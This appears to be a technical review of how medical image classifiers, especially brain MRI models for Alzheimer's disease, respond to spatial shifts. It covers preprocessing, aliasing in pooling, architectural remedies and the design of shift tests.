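# Robustness of Medical Image Classifiers to Spatial Shifts and Other Changes in the Input

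## Scans, slices and the kinds of change a classifier meets

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan or photograph of a patient and returns a label, usually a diagnosis. Most recent ones are deep neural networks, which learn the link between image and label from examples. For example, a network might be trained on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people of similar age. Suppose it returns a high probability of Alzheimer's for one patient's scan. If the same image is moved four millimetres to the left, without being turned or resized, a radiologist would hardly notice the difference, yet the probability may fall. If it falls below the cut-off, the network labels the patient healthy. Robustness is the degree to which a classifier's output stays reliable under a spatial shift like this one, and under more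 complicated changes such as a noisier scan, another scanner or another hospital's patients.

Alzheimer's disease kills nerve cells and shrinks brain tissue, with early losses in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Anatomical MRI shows this shrinkage, or atrophy. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, found 32 studies that applied convolutional networks (networks whose layers slide small filters across an image) directly to such scans. Of these, 25 tried to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from cognitively normal people, a task with limited clinical relevance. It would be more useful to doctors to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia.

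### From the scanner to the network

An MRI scan of the head is a volume, a three-dimensional block of numbers. Each cell in the block is a voxel, and one layer of voxels is a slice. The field of view is the region the scan covers. *Neural Coding of Movement Direction in the Healthy Human Brain* gives typical settings for two kinds of scan. The anatomical scan has 102 slices, each 1.5 mm thick, with voxels 1 mm across within the slice. The functional images are coarser, with 28 slices, each 3.75 mm thick. "In-plane" means within a slice, and "through-plane" means along the axis on which the slices are stacked. A head that shifts 4 mm in-plane moves four voxels in the anatomical scan. The same shift through-plane moves it fewer than three slices in the anatomical scan and about one slice in the functional images.

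Positional error starts in the scanner, because one patient's head rests a little higher or more tilted than the next one's. A displacement at this stage is not quite the same thing as sliding the finished image. Each voxel averages the signal from the tissue inside it. If the border between hippocampus and fluid runs through the middle of a thick slice instead of along its edge, the recorded value is a mixture, and no later step can unmix it. (Coarse sampling also causes aliasing, which comes up with the structure of the network.)

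Software then converts the raw volume into an input of fixed size and format. Nearly every step of this preprocessing can add or remove a positional error.

Reorientation puts the axes of the volume into a standard order and direction. *Ensemble of vision transformer architectures for efficient Alzheimer's Disease classification* presents it as a correction for scanner settings and patient positioning. However, the usual operation only swaps and reverses axes, so it can correct a volume stored on its side but not a head tilted by three degrees.

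Resampling computes new voxel values on a grid with different spacing, which changes how many voxels a given shift covers. The four-millimetre shift is four voxels on the 1 mm grid that Wen and colleagues use, and two on the 2 mm grid of *MEMOIR-VLM*, a model that combines scans with text. *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* resamples each volume to 128 voxels a side, giving voxels of 1.41 × 1.70 × 1.41 mm, so the same shift is 2.8 voxels along two axes and 2.4 along the third. Shifting by a fraction of a voxel requires interpolation between neighbouring values, which blurs the image, so the shifted image differs from the original in fine texture as well as position. Resampling can also introduce an offset, typically half a voxel, when one program treats a coordinate as the centre of a voxel and the next treats it as the corner.

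Registration is the main remedy for positional error. It finds the transformation that best matches a scan to a template brain, commonly one from the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI), so that the same anatomy lands on the same voxel coordinates in every person. Linear registration adjusts at most twelve numbers, three each for moving, turning, scaling and shearing, or nine without shearing. (*MEMOIR-VLM* mislabels its nine-number registration "nonlinear".) Nonlinear registration also warps the brain locally, which removes more of the variation in position. But Alzheimer's disease changes the size and shape of structures, so a warp that fits every hippocampus to the template removes some of the information the classifier needs. *Analysis and visualization of the effect of multiple sclerosis* describes a pipeline that uses only linear registration of the scans, to preserve each subject's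 own brain shape.

A good match removes nearly all of the four millimetres, but a bad one adds new error, and research groups differ in how bad a match they accept. Wen and colleagues scored each registration with a separate network, dropped scans that scored below 0.5, and inspected by eye those between 0.5 and 0.7. Xiao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised MRI-Based Classification of Alzheimer's Disease Using Clinical Pseudo-Labels*, inspected the registrations by eye and corrected by hand the clearly misaligned scans, which they defined as more than 10 mm or 5 degrees out. Under that rule, a scan 6 mm out of place could reach the classifier uncorrected. Some pipelines skip registration. *Optimising brain age estimation through transfer learning* estimates a person's age from head scans after resampling them to 1.4 mm voxels and cropping or padding them to a 182 mm cube, so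 the head's position in the scanner carries over into the input.

Skull stripping removes bone, scalp and other tissue outside the brain, but a mask that is too small also removes brain tissue. In their more extensive pipeline, Wen and colleagues apply one fixed mask in template space because methods that trace each brain separately proved unreliable on their data. A fixed mask removes the right tissue only if registration has first aligned the brain with the template.

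Software crops background or pads with empty voxels to give all volumes the same dimensions. If it crops around the centre of the array, any offset of the head remains, and a head far off-centre may lose tissue at the edge. Cropping to the outline of the brain removes the offset, but scalp left behind by skull stripping can shift the crop.

Intensity scaling comes last. Ordinary MRI values have no fixed unit, so the software rescales them, either by mapping the darkest and brightest voxels to fixed values or by giving every scan the same mean and spread. Xiao and colleagues compute the mean and spread over the full volume before they mask out everything except the brain. The amount of neck and empty space in the volume therefore affects the brain's voxel values, so a change in position can change how bright the brain appears in the network's input.

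### One slice, several slices or the whole volume

The simplest input is a single 2D slice. It needs little memory, and it lets researchers start from networks already trained on everyday photographs. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* describes a typical method, which registers every scan, pads it to 256 voxels a side, and takes axial (horizontal) slice number 127. The model then sees only the anatomy at that position. The slice offset is the distance in millimetres between the slice a model receives and the slice it was meant to receive, and small causes can produce one. For instance, reversing an axis of 256 slices numbered from zero turns slice 127 into slice 128. An in-plane shift only moves the picture within its frame, whereas a through-plane shift replaces it with a different picture. A tilted head gives a slice whose front comes from higher up in the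 brain than its back.

A classifier that uses several slices depends less on any one of them. Wen and colleagues take the sagittal (side-view) slices, drop twenty at each end, and classify each of the remaining 129 separately. They then combine the results in a weighted vote. For each class i, the software adds up wⱼ × pᵢⱼ over all slices j and picks the class with the largest sum. Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of class i according to slice j, and wⱼ reflects how accurate that slice position was on earlier data. Because the weights are tied to slice numbers, if the head sits four millimetres to one side, each weight is applied to anatomy four slices away from the anatomy it was based on. A vote of 129 slices should still be steadier than a single slice, but a shift moves all the slices together, so their errors may not cancel. 2.5D designs take in a few neighbouring slices at once, which adds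 a little depth. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, point out that combining slices samples many locations without preserving the continuous geometry of the brain.

A whole-volume network receives that geometry intact. After a small shift in any direction, the evidence is still inside the input, except at the edges. However, each scan supplies only one training example, compared with 129 when it is sliced. Designs based on 3D patches or on one region fall between whole-volume and slice-based networks. For example, Wen and colleagues place a 50 mm cube around each hippocampus at a point chosen on the template.

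A model that takes three-dimensional input can still depend on position. Xiao and colleagues' system first produces a map of disease probability across the whole brain, then feeds the values at 1,000 fixed coordinates of that map to a second, smaller network. If the brain moves, those coordinates fall on different tissue. Sensitivity to position can also be useful. Dinsdale, Bluemke and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies*, note that the location of a structure can be informative in a medical image, which is rarely true in a photograph. For example, a dark patch on an anatomical brain scan is normal in the fluid-filled ventricles but a cause for alarm almost anywhere else.

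### Position, acquisition and population

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a notation that distinguishes these changes. Y is the diagnosis, Z is the patient's actual anatomy and X is the image. Alzheimer's disease, for example, alters the anatomy, and the image is an imperfect measurement of that anatomy. A distribution shift, meaning any systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, can arise at each of these links.

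Acquisition changes, such as those in noise, movement during the scan, contrast settings and the make of scanner, alter P(X|Z), the image that a given anatomy produces. *RadEdit* (2023), a method for stress-testing models with edited images, also lists patient positioning under acquisition, which is correct in this notation. Position still deserves separate treatment because a tester can apply a translation alone and specify its exact size in millimetres, while a new scanner may change resolution, contrast and noise together.

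Population changes are differences in who is scanned. An older group has smaller brains even if no one in it is ill, which is a change in P(Z). Patients at an earlier stage of disease show less atrophy under the same diagnosis. This is a change in P(Z|Y), which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. Prevalence, P(Y), is the share of people who have the disease, and it can differ between two clinics even if patients with the same diagnosis look the same at both.

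The meaning of the label can change as well. In the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large multicentre study, physicians assign one of three labels: normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's. OASIS, another public collection, has only two labels, and Wen and colleagues count its participants with mild cognitive impairment as Alzheimer's cases. The same prediction for the same scan can therefore be correct under one dataset's labels but wrong under the other's. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this kind of change concept shift and ranks it as the most severe.

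A new hospital tends to bring several of these changes at once, and it may be impossible to tell which from the outputs alone. If a model begins to flag twice as many people, the clinic may be seeing more patients with dementia, or a new scanner may be producing images that the model is more likely to classify as diseased. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) addresses this ambiguity. The two cases need different remedies, because adjusting the outputs for a new prevalence works only if nothing else has changed.

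Within each of these kinds, some changes should leave the answer alone, and others remove the evidence for it. Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. It would change an outline drawn on the image, so the outline should move when the image moves, a property called equivariance. A laboratory diagnosis would stay the same, so the output should too, which is called invariance. But an edit that cannot change the true diagnosis can still make it impossible to recover from the image. An axial slice two millimetres from the intended one shows nearly the same hippocampus, but a slice four centimetres higher shows none of it. Heavy blur can erase the border of the hippocampus, and a tight crop can cut off the temporal lobe. When the evidence has been lost, a changed answer is little evidence about robustness, and a confident unchanged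 one may even be a bad sign.

The boundary depends on the input design. A through-plane shift of four millimetres removes almost no evidence from a whole-volume network's input, but may remove a good deal from a single-slice network's.

### Measuring performance

Developers divide their data into a training set, from which the network learns its parameters, a validation set, which they use for choices such as when to stop training, and a test set, which they leave untouched until the end. Xiao and colleagues, for example, split 417 ADNI participants into sets of 300, 60 and 57. The data must be split by patient rather than by image, so that all slices and repeat visits from one person are in the same set. Otherwise the network can score well by recognising people, a form of data leakage that matters most for slice-based designs. Chen and colleagues add that the split must come before augmentation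 (the creation of extra training images by small alterations) and before any normalisation fitted to the data.

An external test uses data from a cohort or hospital not used in training. Xiao and colleagues fixed their model and its cut-off on ADNI validation data, then applied both unchanged to three other cohorts. This kind of test exposes the model to the mixture of changes at a new site. A perturbation test isolates one change by altering each input in a controlled way and comparing the outputs.

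Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. Wen and colleagues' sample from the Australian AIBL cohort includes 429 cognitively normal people and 76 with Alzheimer's disease, so a program that called everybody healthy would be 85% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy in each group, here 100% and 0%, and gives that program 50%, the same as random guessing. In a two-group task, accuracy among patients is called sensitivity and accuracy among healthy people is called specificity.

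Accuracy also changes with prevalence, as does the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that both measures can differ substantially once a model is used in the clinic. Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value*, plot the effect of prevalence for a test with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 90%. At those values, a positive result is correct about 91% of the time if half of the people tested are ill, and about 34% of the time if one in twenty is.

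The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing models because it needs no cut-off, but for the same reason it can miss the failure in the opening case. If a displaced head lowered everybody's score by the same amount, the ordering and the AUC would not change, but every patient just above the cut-off would drop below it. Consistency and worst-case accuracy can catch this failure because they compare each person's outputs with and without the displacement.

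## Why a small shift can change a network's output

A convolutional network can give a different diagnosis when a head lies four millimetres further to the left, because several parts of the network are sensitive to small shifts. Computer vision researchers assumed for years that such a shift would not matter, since the network slides the same filters over every part of an image. That reasoning holds for the convolution itself but not for those other parts.

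### Convolution, pooling and aliasing

Let S be the operation that moves an image by some fixed distance, and let f be a network or one of its layers. Then f is equivariant if, for every image x and every shift S,

f(S(x)) = S(f(x)),

and invariant if

f(S(x)) = f(x).

In one dimension, a convolution with weights w computes y[n] = Σₖ w[k] · x[n+k]. If the signal moves d places, x[n−d] replaces x[n], and the output at n becomes Σₖ w[k] · x[n−d+k]. This equals y[n−d], the old output moved d places, so convolution is equivariant. The nonlinear step that follows is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It is also equivariant, because it treats each value separately.

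A classifier needs invariance, which it can get by ending with a step that ignores position, usually global average pooling. This step replaces each feature map (the output of one filter at all positions) with its mean, which stays the same when the map moves. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that, ignoring what happens at the border, a network built only from these parts gives the same output for every shift of any image, including images unlike anything in its training set.

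Practical networks also subsample, keeping only every second value or so, which saves memory and lets later filters cover more of the image. Max pooling of width 2 and stride 2, for example, takes the larger of two neighbouring values, then moves on two places. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example of how a shift can change the result. The sequence 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 splits into the pairs (0,0), (1,1), (0,0), (1,1), and pooling gives 0,1,0,1. If the sequence shifts by one place, with the value that drops off one end re-entering at the other, the pairs become (0,1), (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), and pooling gives 1,1,1,1. The mean rises from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling cannot remove the difference.

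The pooling can be split into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 and is equivariant. The second discards every other value. It keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values for the original sequence and, in effect, the other four for the shifted one.

The sampling theorem explains why the two selections differ. Samples represent a signal faithfully only if they are taken at least twice as often as its fastest oscillation. In 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1, the fastest oscillation alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 around a mean of 0.75. Taking every second value captures the same point of this oscillation each time, so it looks like a constant. This constant lowers the mean to 0.5 on one grid and raises it to 1 on the other. This effect, in which detail too fine for the sampling grid appears as something else, is called aliasing.

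A shift by two places does no harm in this example because the sequence lines up with the grid again. A network that reduces resolution by a total factor of N is equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of N. Zhang measured this inside VGG, an older network with five pooling steps, and found that N doubled at each step. On a 1 mm grid, a brain shifted by four voxels would still line up after two halvings but not after the third. Azulay and Weiss estimated a factor of about 60 for a network called InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance holds for about one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts. The same factor along three axes would reduce this to about one in 216,000.

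The pattern also appears in accuracy. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) trained a simple network with global average pooling on handwritten digits, using pooling windows of 2, 3 and 4 pixels. Accuracy rose and fell as they shifted the digits, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the window size.

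### Borders, dense layers and patches

Zero padding, like subsampling, can make a network's output depend on position. A filter centred on the edge of an image reaches past it, and most networks fill the missing places with zeros. Take a row of five ones and a filter that adds up three neighbours. With zero padding the output is 2,3,3,3,2, so the ends differ from the middle. A second pass gives 5,8,9,8,5. After two layers, each distance from the border has a different value, although the input was the same everywhere. Each additional layer spreads the effect further inward.

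Trained networks encode a lot of information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks already trained to classify photographs, then trained one extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position. When that layer was applied to the features of a ResNet, a common deep network, its predictions had a rank correlation with the true position of 0.93 on photographs and 0.99 on entirely black images. When the same layer was applied directly to the images, the correlations were 0.01 and 0. A black image contains no clues to position, so the information must have come from how the network handles the border. A follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), *Position, Padding and Predictions*, supports this, since networks without padding did not encode position. It also found that position information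 could help or hurt, depending on the task.

Global average pooling does not discard all information about an object's position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, built a network with one convolutional layer and a global maximum at the end, which in theory has no access to location. It still learned to classify perfectly where in the image a patch lay, because of effects at the image border. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) finds that the remaining position information is in the channels. Averaging removes the spatial layout of each feature map, but which maps are active can still depend on where the object was.

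Global averaging is still much better than the older design, which flattens the last feature maps into a long list and gives each entry its own weight in a fully connected layer, so a feature that moves one cell is multiplied by a different weight. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared the two designs in VGG-16 on 160 classes of photographs, with shifts of up to 50 pixels. Relative to the centred position, accuracy fell by 0.09 on average in the original network, and by 0.05 and 0.06 in two versions that used global averages instead. In a third version, which used global averages but kept a flattening step, it also fell by 0.09. The more accurate of the first two versions had 82,000 trainable parameters instead of 5.2 million, and was slightly more accurate than the original.

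Vision transformers encode position in their input. A typical one cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. It then adds a learned code for the patch's place in the grid, because the attention layers that follow would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. A shift of exactly 16 pixels keeps most patch contents intact but moves them to the neighbouring place in the grid, where they get a different code. Some designs instead use codes for the distance between two patches, which solves the problem for 16-pixel shifts, but a one-pixel shift still changes the contents of every patch.

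### Training on centred images

Azulay and Weiss drew attention to how small shifts change the output of trained networks in practice. They tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and moved each photograph by a single pixel. The predicted class changed in up to 30% of cases.

That figure comes from photographs shrunk to 100 pixels and placed at random on a black background, where one version of ResNet50 changed its answer 29% of the time and another 20%. When the researchers instead took an ordinary crop and moved the crop window by one pixel, the same two versions changed 14% and 6% of their answers. Those rates are still too high for a change that nobody can see. The networks had seen randomly placed crops throughout their training, which should teach a network to ignore position. Why did this work for ordinary crops and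 not for the shrunken photographs?

Azulay and Weiss argue that training favours stable outputs only on the training images. Photographers usually centre the subject and fill the frame with it, and nearly every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet is a centred close-up of a face. A network can therefore reach zero training error without learning to give stable outputs for a small terrier in a corner. To test this, they measured how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted class of the most typical photographs, but it changed that of the least typical nearly 30% of the time, even with ordinary crops.

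Another possible explanation is that unusual images get uncertain predictions, which flip easily whatever the cause. The two explanations are hard to separate completely. However, the researchers also measured how much the predicted probability changed, to avoid counting trivial flips between two nearly equal classes, and found the same pattern. They also found that similarity to the training images predicted the instability better than another network's confidence did.

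These networks date from the 2010s and were trained on about a million images, but larger models trained on far more varied data can also be sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two models with very large training sets (two billion image-text pairs for OpenCLIP). They moved the crop window by one pixel, as if someone had turned the camera very slightly, and used only photographs whose subject stayed fully in view. For about 40% of the images, some one-pixel shift altered the model's internal representation enough to change which of 1,300 pictures of the same class was the image's nearest neighbour.

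This is a demanding measure, and the class labels were much steadier. DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel shift for 93% of the images, and under every shift of up to nine pixels for 84%. The size of the training set does not seem to be the reason. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet alone, kept its label under every one-pixel shift for 94% of the images, compared with 86% for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 85% for OpenCLIP. The representation also matters when someone trains a new classifier on top of it, as is common in medicine.

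### Changing the architecture

The most direct fix is not to subsample. Azulay and Weiss did this for 32×32-pixel images and got perfect invariance to shifts at about the same accuracy, roughly 80%. The obstacle is the extra computation, particularly for 3D scans. Each time a network skips halving the resolution, it has eight times as many voxels to process in a scan, compared with four times as many pixels in a photograph.

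Zhang's alternative, blur pooling, takes the maximum at every position as before, averages neighbouring values, and then discards every second one. In the example above, a blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns the two disagreeing outputs into 0.5,1,0.5,1 and 0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75. The sequences still differ, but both now have a mean of 0.75, because the blur has removed the oscillation that caused the problem. Blur pooling also works for convolutions with a stride. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, blurs the result and then subsamples it. On ImageNet, blur pooling raised ResNet50's consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the width of the blur, and, surprisingly, also raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

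The gain is modest because the next nonlinearity can bring the problem back. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, blurring and subsampling turn a single spike into 0,4,4,0, or into 1,6,1,0 if the spike is moved by one place. Both sequences add up to 8, but if the next layer suppresses everything below 5, the first loses all its values and the second keeps its 6. In their tests, the predictions of networks with blur pooling still changed about 15% of the time on the shrunken photographs.

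Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, leave the aliasing alone and change the choice of grid. Subsampling an image by two in each direction can start from any of four positions, which gives four candidate outputs. Shifting the image by a pixel produces the same four candidates in a different order (apart from a possible shift within each). A standard network always takes the first. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, works as follows:

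1. Compute all four candidates.
2. Measure the size of each, as the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. Keep the largest and pass it on.

In the running example, the candidates are 0,1,0,1 and 1,1,1,1, and the rule selects 1,1,1,1 whether or not the input has moved. A later ReLU doesn't change this, since it receives the same values in both cases. A 3D scan would have eight candidates instead of the four for a 2D image. With a ResNet-18 on small photographs, consistency rose from 90.9% to 100% and accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%. Consistency was 100% even before training.

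A network can be perfectly consistent and still misclassify images. When they turned the test photographs upside down, the network remained 100% consistent but classified only 45% of them correctly.

Adaptive sampling also relies on shifts being whole pixels. A half-pixel shift creates new values by interpolation, so the set of candidates changes. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) reports that, in a more modern network, adaptive sampling reached nearly 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts but only 93.2% for half-pixel shifts, compared with 92.0% with no remedy. The paper's own approach removes aliasing everywhere, including in the nonlinearities. The sharp corner in a ReLU creates arbitrarily fine detail, which no grid can represent, whereas a quadratic function at most doubles the highest frequency in the signal. The network therefore moves to a finer grid, applies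 the quadratic there, filters out the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent, and returns to the original grid. Consistency was 100% for both whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.0%, and training took 418 hours instead of 84.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) extended this to transformers. It replaced the abrupt cut into patches with filtered, gradual subsampling and dropped the position codes. It built on a model whose attention compares channels instead of patches, by multiplying two feature maps and summing the products over all positions. A shift moves both maps together, so the sum stays the same. Quadratic nonlinearities hurt accuracy too much here, so Michaeli and Soudry kept a standard smooth one on a finer grid and accepted slightly less than perfect consistency.

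| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, baseline | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% |
| Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% |
| Small, baseline | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
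| Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

Worst-case accuracy counts a photograph as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction. For the smaller baseline, it is almost 20 points below ordinary accuracy, so the network classified about one photograph in five correctly in its original position but wrongly at one or more of these shifts. The alias-free version loses less than one point. It again takes longer to train, at 487 hours compared with 69 for the larger of the two models.

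### When new content enters at the border

All the perfect or near-perfect scores above come from cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. The theorem holds for these shifts because they only rearrange the pixels, and a network that also wraps its filters around the edge has no border to detect. But when a camera turns or a patient lies differently, one column of pixels disappears and a column that was not in the original image takes its place. The new image is not a cyclic shift of the old one, so the theorem doesn't apply. The difference starts in one column, and each layer of filters spreads it further inward.

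Chaman and Dokmanić measured the effect by repeating their test with ordinary zero padding and moving crops. Consistency with adaptive sampling dropped from 100% to between 92.5% and 95.2%, depending on the network. For ResNet-18 it was 95.1%, the same as with the widest blur. Shifman and Weiss found that even for the alias-free convolutional network, which is guaranteed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, some realistic one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour of about one photograph in ten. That is far better than the 40% for the large pretrained models. But no architecture can be fully invariant to realistic shifts, since a large enough shift moves the object out of the picture.

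Shifman and Weiss propose a different remedy, which leaves the network as it is and changes what goes into it. Their procedure scores every possible crop of a fixed size with a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of its pixels, and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. The formula need not find the object. It only has to depend on nothing but the crop's contents, so that the same crop wins again after the image has moved. This fails when the winning crop lies so close to the edge that the shift cuts it off, or when a better one comes into view. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, then for an image n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the share of images that keep the same crop under every shift is at least

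((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

With n = 224 and k = 140, this gives 91% for one pixel, 69% for four and 42% for nine. Actual results are better because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. With DINOv2, the share of images whose nearest neighbour stayed the same under every one-pixel shift rose from 62% to 95%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to about 82.5%. The method needs no retraining, but it covers only whole-pixel shifts, and cropping to that size discards about 60% of the image. A dog is usually still recognizable in what remains of a photograph, but the discarded part of a brain scan might contain the hippocampus.

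### From photographs to scans

All of these experiments used photographs or handwritten digits. The arithmetic of subsampling also applies to scans, because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows, but the percentages do not carry over. ImageNet has many classes that are easy to confuse, including dozens of dog breeds, so a small change in the output has many ways to change the predicted class. A network that tells Alzheimer's patients from healthy people separates only two classes, which should make its predictions more stable, but the disease is a matter of degree and many patients may lie close to the boundary between them. It's not clear in advance which effect is larger.

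The guarantees for cyclic shifts may suit scans better than photographs. Michaeli and colleagues point out that when an object lies on a uniform background, as in a retinal photograph, a real shift and a cyclic one produce the same image. A skull-stripped brain surrounded by empty voxels is another example. For the guarantee to hold, the empty margin must be wider than the shift and have exactly the same value everywhere, and the network must wrap its filters around the edge. A whole-head scan fails the first condition because the neck continues past the bottom of the image, so an upward shift brings in more of it. An unmasked scan fails the second because the air around the head contains noise. Most networks fail the third because they use zero padding. Setting the background to zero does not fully remove the difference between background and padding, because later layers usually add a constant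 to every value, which makes the background nonzero while the padding stays at zero.

These results also hold only for certain kinds of shift. Real heads are rarely out of position by a whole number of voxels, so results for half-voxel shifts are more relevant than those for whole-voxel shifts. Even the alias-free guarantee assumes ideal interpolation, which standard software only approximates. For a network that takes a single slice, none of this covers through-plane shifts.

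The training data may also make a network sensitive to shifts. Registration centres brains far more strictly than photographers centre their subjects. If the explanation from Azulay and Weiss is right, training on registered scans would do little to make a network stable when scans are displaced, so it would be reliable only as long as registration succeeds. The same explanation suggests that forcing invariance on such a network could reduce its accuracy, a possibility Azulay and Weiss raise for datasets with a strong centring bias. The loss may be smaller than this suggests, since a network can ignore the position of the whole brain and still use a dark patch's position relative to the rest of the brain, provided its filters cover enough of the brain to include both.

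## How to design and score a shift test

The most direct way to test whether a network depends on good registration is to shift the scans deliberately and rerun the network on them. The code is only a short loop, but some choices in it can change the output for reasons unrelated to position, and others can hide a real effect.

### What to move, and at which stage

The most realistic way to test a shift is to move the patient and scan again. In *Reliability of structural MRI measurements*, participants had two identical scans in a row, climbed out of the scanner and back in for a third, and tilted their heads down for a fourth. They were asked to tilt about ten degrees and tilted 7.61 degrees on average. The difference between the first two scans, when nobody deliberately moved, is the baseline for judging the other two. But scanner time is expensive and patients can't move by an exact distance,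 such as four millimetres, so testers usually shift the finished image instead.

Shifting an image digitally is a reasonable substitute for moving the patient in anatomical scans. *Characterizing geometric distortions of 3D sequences in clinical head MRI* reports that moving the patient table by up to 20 mm in either direction changed image distortion only slightly on the two scanners studied. The substitute is worse for diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Kanakaraj, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Is correction for gradient nonlinearity necessary in a brain diffusion tensor MRI*, found that the head's distance from the centre of the magnet was the main cause of one type of measurement error. A digital shift therefore omits the changes in voxel values that moving a real head would cause.

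The tester must also decide where in the pipeline to apply the shift. The robustness test in *BrainDINO* (2026), a brain MRI model pretrained for general use, changes the contrast of raw volumes and adds artefacts before any preprocessing, but does not shift them. If a tester shifted the volumes at that stage, registration would undo most of the shift and the network would receive almost the same input as before. A perfect score would then be useful evidence that registration works, but we would learn very little about the network. Shifting the scan after registration is also useful, because it tests how the network itself handles a registration error of that size.

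Preprocessing can also undo a shift by accident. The scan file includes a table that links each voxel to a position in the scanner. If the software moves the voxels and updates the table to match, the next resampling step may move them back. A shift applied before intensity scaling can also change the brain's brightness. Looking at a few of the final inputs before running the whole test can help catch these problems.

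### How far to move it

For a pipeline without registration, the range of shifts should reflect how patients lie in the scanner. Kanakaraj and colleagues used 948 scanning sessions from 327 older adults. Compared with the scan of one randomly chosen participant, some heads were shifted by up to about 10 mm along an axis and others by 10 to 20 mm. Most rotations were under 5 degrees, and some were between 5 and 10. These figures describe how much the positions of two heads can differ, not how far a head lies from the centre of the scanner. A range of ±20 mm would cover these shifts.

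Rotations and shifts are hard to compare directly, but a formula in Mirhakimi, Chatelain and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration*, puts them on one scale:

displacement = |t| + 50 × (π/180) × |r|,

where t is the shift in millimetres, r is the rotation in degrees, and 50 mm is roughly the radius of an adult brain. One degree counts as 0.87 mm, so tilting the head by five degrees moves tissue near the surface by about 4.4 mm and tissue at the centre of rotation hardly at all. A test that only slides the image cannot reproduce this. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026), a study of models for planning radiotherapy, tested shifts of 3 to 5 mm and rotations of 2 to 5 degrees, and the rotations did more damage in every model.

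For a pipeline with registration, the relevant distance is the error that remains after registration. In *Application of the anatomical fiducials framework to a clinical dataset of patients*, raters marked 32 landmarks on scans of people with Parkinson's disease. The landmarks were on average 4.15 mm from their template positions after linear registration and 3.34 mm after nonlinear registration. The nonlinear error ranged from 1.11 mm at the anterior commissure, a small bundle of fibres near the middle of the brain, to 7.36 mm at the back of one of the ventricles. *The impact of localization and registration accuracy* reports median errors of 1.39 mm for the anterior commissure and 1.42 mm for the posterior commissure.

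These figures suggest a range of about ±8 mm when registration has succeeded. Brains differ in shape and landmarks can miss in different directions, so a landmark error of 7 mm doesn't mean that the whole brain is 7 mm out of place. Shifting the whole image by 7 mm probably exaggerates the usual error, although it may be about right for one structure. Failed registrations can be much further out. Xiao and colleagues accepted errors of up to 10 mm, so a test of their system should cover shifts up to at least 10 mm.

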